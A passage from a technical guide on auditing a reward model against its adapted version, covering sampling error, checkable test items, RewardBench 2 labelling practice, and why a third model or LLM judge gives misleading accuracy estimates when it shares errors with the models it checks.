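The estimated accuracies are about 83% for the base model and 81% for the adapted model. The extra labels do not change this two-point difference, but the 138 errors that predate the adaptation are a bigger problem than the 50 it introduced or the 30 it removed.

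With 15 errors in a sample of only 100, the true error rate among agreements could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%, which puts the base reward model's accuracy between about 76% and 88%. Narrowing this to about three points on either side would take more than 400 labels.

Reviewers need the same blinding as for flips, because a reviewer who knows that both models scored an answer higher may defer to them. The audit can find only errors that reviewers recognise, so if reviewers are as biased toward confident answers as the reward models are, it will miss that bias.

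### Items with checkable answers

A team can rely less on reviewers by including prompts whose answers it can check with a program or against a known solution. It can then measure each model's accuracy without treating either model as the standard for the other. These prompts also make it easy to test for known biases. To test whether a model favors responses that agree with the user, a team needs only a question with a known answer and a second version in which the user suggests a wrong answer.

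*RewardBench 2* shows how much work reliable labels take. To test precise instruction following, the researchers added constraints to prompts, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence, and used a program to check whether each answer complied. All four answers to a prompt came from the same language model. With different models, a good answer that broke the constraint might have competed with a poor one that met it, leaving the right choice unclear. The researchers also dropped constraints that badly damaged the writing, such as making successive words start with successive letters of the alphabet.

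For maths, they took the most common answer among several models' attempts as the provisional solution and had a language model grade the rest. They then checked every item by hand, because automatic graders make mistakes on rounding, units and long answers.

The factuality labels relied on two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers discarded the items the two disagreed on, about 30% of the total. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it probably also removes many of the hardest questions, where reward models are more likely to be wrong. Errors that both language models make can still remain in the labels.

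The wider limitation is that checkable questions are a small and unusual part of general use. Fein and colleagues note that most of their study is limited to verifiable tasks. A reward model that keeps its accuracy on arithmetic may still have changed how it scores condolence letters, and no program can check those scores. Checkable items are best as one category of the panel, with their results kept separate.

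### A third model

A third reward model, or a language model acting as a judge, is the cheapest source of a second opinion. It can even seem to make labels unnecessary. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and make their errors independently, their rate of agreement g₁₂ satisfies

$$2g_{12} - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$$

Three models give three such equations, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies. For the first model,

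$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2g_{12} - 1)(2g_{13} - 1)}{2g_{23} - 1}$$

This fails badly for a base reward model and its adapted version, because their errors are far from independent. In the example, the base model is 83.2% accurate, the adapted model is 81.2% accurate, and they agree 92% of the time. With a third model that is 80% accurate and independent of both, the formula gives 97% for the base model and 94% for the adapted one. These estimates are too high because much of the agreement between the two models comes from shared errors, which the formula counts as evidence of accuracy.

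Using the third model only to judge the flips avoids that problem, but it may make some of the same errors as the base model. The next table compares three judges on the 80 flips. The second and third judges each judge 60 flips correctly.

| Judge | Flips awarded to base | Flips awarded to adapted model | Estimated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 50 | 30 | −2 points |
| Right on 75%, errors at random | 45 | 35 | −1 point |
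| Right on 75%, shares half of the base's errors | 60 | 20 | −4 points |

The third judge is right on 45 of the 50 flips that the base reward model gets right, but on only 15 of the 30 that the base model gets wrong. These errors double the apparent loss, whereas random errors at the same overall accuracy would halve it, so overall accuracy is not enough to choose a judge.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises the concern that language models are less useful for overseeing one another when they are similar. It proposes a similarity measure, CAPA, and examines language models as judges and as annotators of training data. When comparing two reward models, a sensible precaution is to choose a third with a different developer, underlying language model and preference data. The third model may still share their biases, since the five models that Fein and colleagues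 tested came from three developers and all were biased against hedging.

Averaging the scores of several judges isn't guaranteed to help either. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical questions, using scores from language-model judges as rewards. The model scored 0.339 on a health benchmark when trained with the best single judge, but only 0.307 with the average of two judges. The score rose to 0.347 when the researchers excluded the roughly 5% of answers on which those two judges disagreed most. Because the experiment concerns training rewards, it is only indirect evidence about judging flips, but it supports having people review the flips on which judges differ. An audit shouldn't drop those flips, because they include many of the pairs that most need a decision.

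The labelled agreements provide a direct test of a proposed third model. In the example, reviewers found 15 pairs that both reward models got wrong. If the third model also gets 12 of them wrong, it would expose only three of the errors, and it would probably miss most of the errors in the other 820 agreements too. An estimate from 15 cases is rough, but it is a better guide than the third model's leaderboard position.
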